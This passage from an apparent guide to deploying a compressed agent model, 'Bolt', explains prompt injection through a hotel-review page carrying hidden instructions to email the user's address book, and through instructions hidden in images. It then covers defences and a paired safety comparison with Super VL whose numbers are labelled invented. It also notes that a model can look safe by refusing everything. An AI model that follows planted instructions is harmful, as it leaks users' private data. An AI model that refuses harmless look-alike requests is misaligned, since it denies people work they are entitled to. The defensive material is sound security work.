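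None of these studies included Bolt 74B-A9B. They suggest that a 2-bit model can keep most of its tool-calling ability, but they don't show how often Bolt refuses, invents facts or fills in a wrong value. The pruned Puzzle-75B gives some reason for concern about facts, since its largest proportional loss was on expert questions.

### Prompt injection

An agent reads web pages, emails and files written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in this material in the hope that the agent will follow them. For example, a page of hotel reviews might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to email the user's address book to the attacker. A human visitor wouldn't see it, but the harness would pass it to Bolt with the rest of the page.

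The attack works because instructions and data reach the model in the same sequence of tokens. The chat template marks which tokens came from the user and which from a tool, and training teaches the model to give them different weight. But that weighting is a learned tendency, and nothing in the network blocks an instruction that comes from a web page.

Pictures create the same risk. An attacker can put small-print instructions in a screenshot or scanned invoice, and Bolt may read them with the rest of the image. A filter that examines only text won't detect them.

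Scale AI's test of planted instructions gives some idea of how vulnerable Bolt is. The standard model ignored 47% of them. These instructions tried to make it waste tokens, and Bolt might more often ignore one that asks for a password. Still, an agent that reads the open web needs protection that works even when the model follows a planted instruction. Even the improved rate of 93% wouldn't be enough, because if an agent came across ten planted instructions and each had a 7% chance of working, at least one would work 52% of the time.

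### Limiting the damage

The programmer Simon Willison observed in 2025 that data theft by prompt injection needs three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. An agent that lacks any one of them can't leak data this way. For example, a research agent can browse the web freely if it can't open private files. An agent that handles insurance claims can read private files and documents from strangers if it has no email tool or internet access.

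Permissions should be as narrow as the job allows, and the harness or operating system has to enforce them, because the model may not follow an instruction such as "never delete files". If Bolt only needs to summarize a folder, its account can have read access to that folder and nothing else. Web access needs extra care because a page request can itself send data out, for example in the address.

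The harness can ask a person to confirm actions that can't be undone, such as payments, emails and deletions. It should show the recipient, amount or file name taken directly from the request, because a summary written by Bolt could be wrong or shaped by a planted instruction. Confirmation works best when it is rare, since people asked to confirm 50 actions an hour tend to approve them without reading.

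An isolated workspace, such as a container or virtual machine, limits what the agent can reach if other safeguards fail. It should hold copies of the files the task needs and no saved passwords. VentureBeat (2026) describes NVIDIA's version, NemoClaw, which adds a sandbox and privacy controls to the open-source agent platform OpenClaw and runs on GeForce RTX PCs. An agent with unrestricted internet access can still leak whatever is inside its sandbox.

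Software that inspects requests and tool calls adds another layer of protection. NVIDIA offers NeMo Guardrails, which it says helps against prompt injection. *助力AI管控* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, covers NVIDIA's Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for finding a model's weaknesses and measuring whether a fix works. Cisco contributed tools for checking tool calls and protecting personal information. These checks will miss some attacks, so they work best alongside narrow permissions.

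### Comparing Bolt with Super VL

To find out what compression changed, a developer can give Bolt and Super VL the same prompts and compare the answers one by one. NVIDIA itself says, in its documentation for an earlier safety model, that models built into larger systems need additional testing with data from the intended use. The test can work as follows:

1. Write four sets of about 100 prompts each, based on the agent's real job: harmful requests that the model should decline, harmless requests that resemble them, ordinary tool tasks, and tool tasks with a planted instruction in a document or picture. The harmless set matters because, as Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) points out, a model can look safe by refusing everything.
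2. Replace the real tools with dummies that record each request and return a prepared result. A dangerous request then does no damage.
3. As in the comparison with a rival, use the exact Bolt file that the agent will use and the same settings for both models. Super VL should take up about 75 GB at four bits, so it should fit on a DGX Spark. A hosted copy also works if the prompts contain no private data, but the host may have added a filter that makes Super VL look safer than it is.
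4. Judge the answers blind. For tool tasks, check the tool, every value and whether the agent stopped when it should have.
5. For each set, count the prompts that only Super VL handled correctly and those that only Bolt did.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Prompts | Only Super VL correct | Only Bolt correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 14 | 4 |
| 100 harmless look-alikes | 3 | 5 |
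| 100 tool tasks | 12 | 7 |
| 100 tool tasks with a planted instruction | 11 | 2 |

Bolt answered ten more harmful requests than Super VL, a difference with a p-value of about 0.03 on the paired test described earlier. On the tool tasks, Bolt's total was only five lower, which could be chance, but the two models had different results on 19 of them. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) found the same pattern in compressed models, where many answers changed even though overall accuracy hardly moved. A developer who wrote instructions to suit Super VL may have to revise them for Bolt.

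This comparison can't separate the effect of pruning from that of 2-bit storage. Running the same prompts through the much larger 16-bit Bolt would separate them. If the 16-bit version refuses as reliably as Super VL and the 2-bit version doesn't, a 4-bit file may solve the problem, provided the machine has enough memory to run it.

If Bolt resists all 100 planted instructions, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). A real attacker can also keep rewording an instruction until it works, which a fixed set of prompts doesn't test. So a perfect score doesn't justify removing the confirmation step for a tool that can empty an account or delete the only copy of a file.
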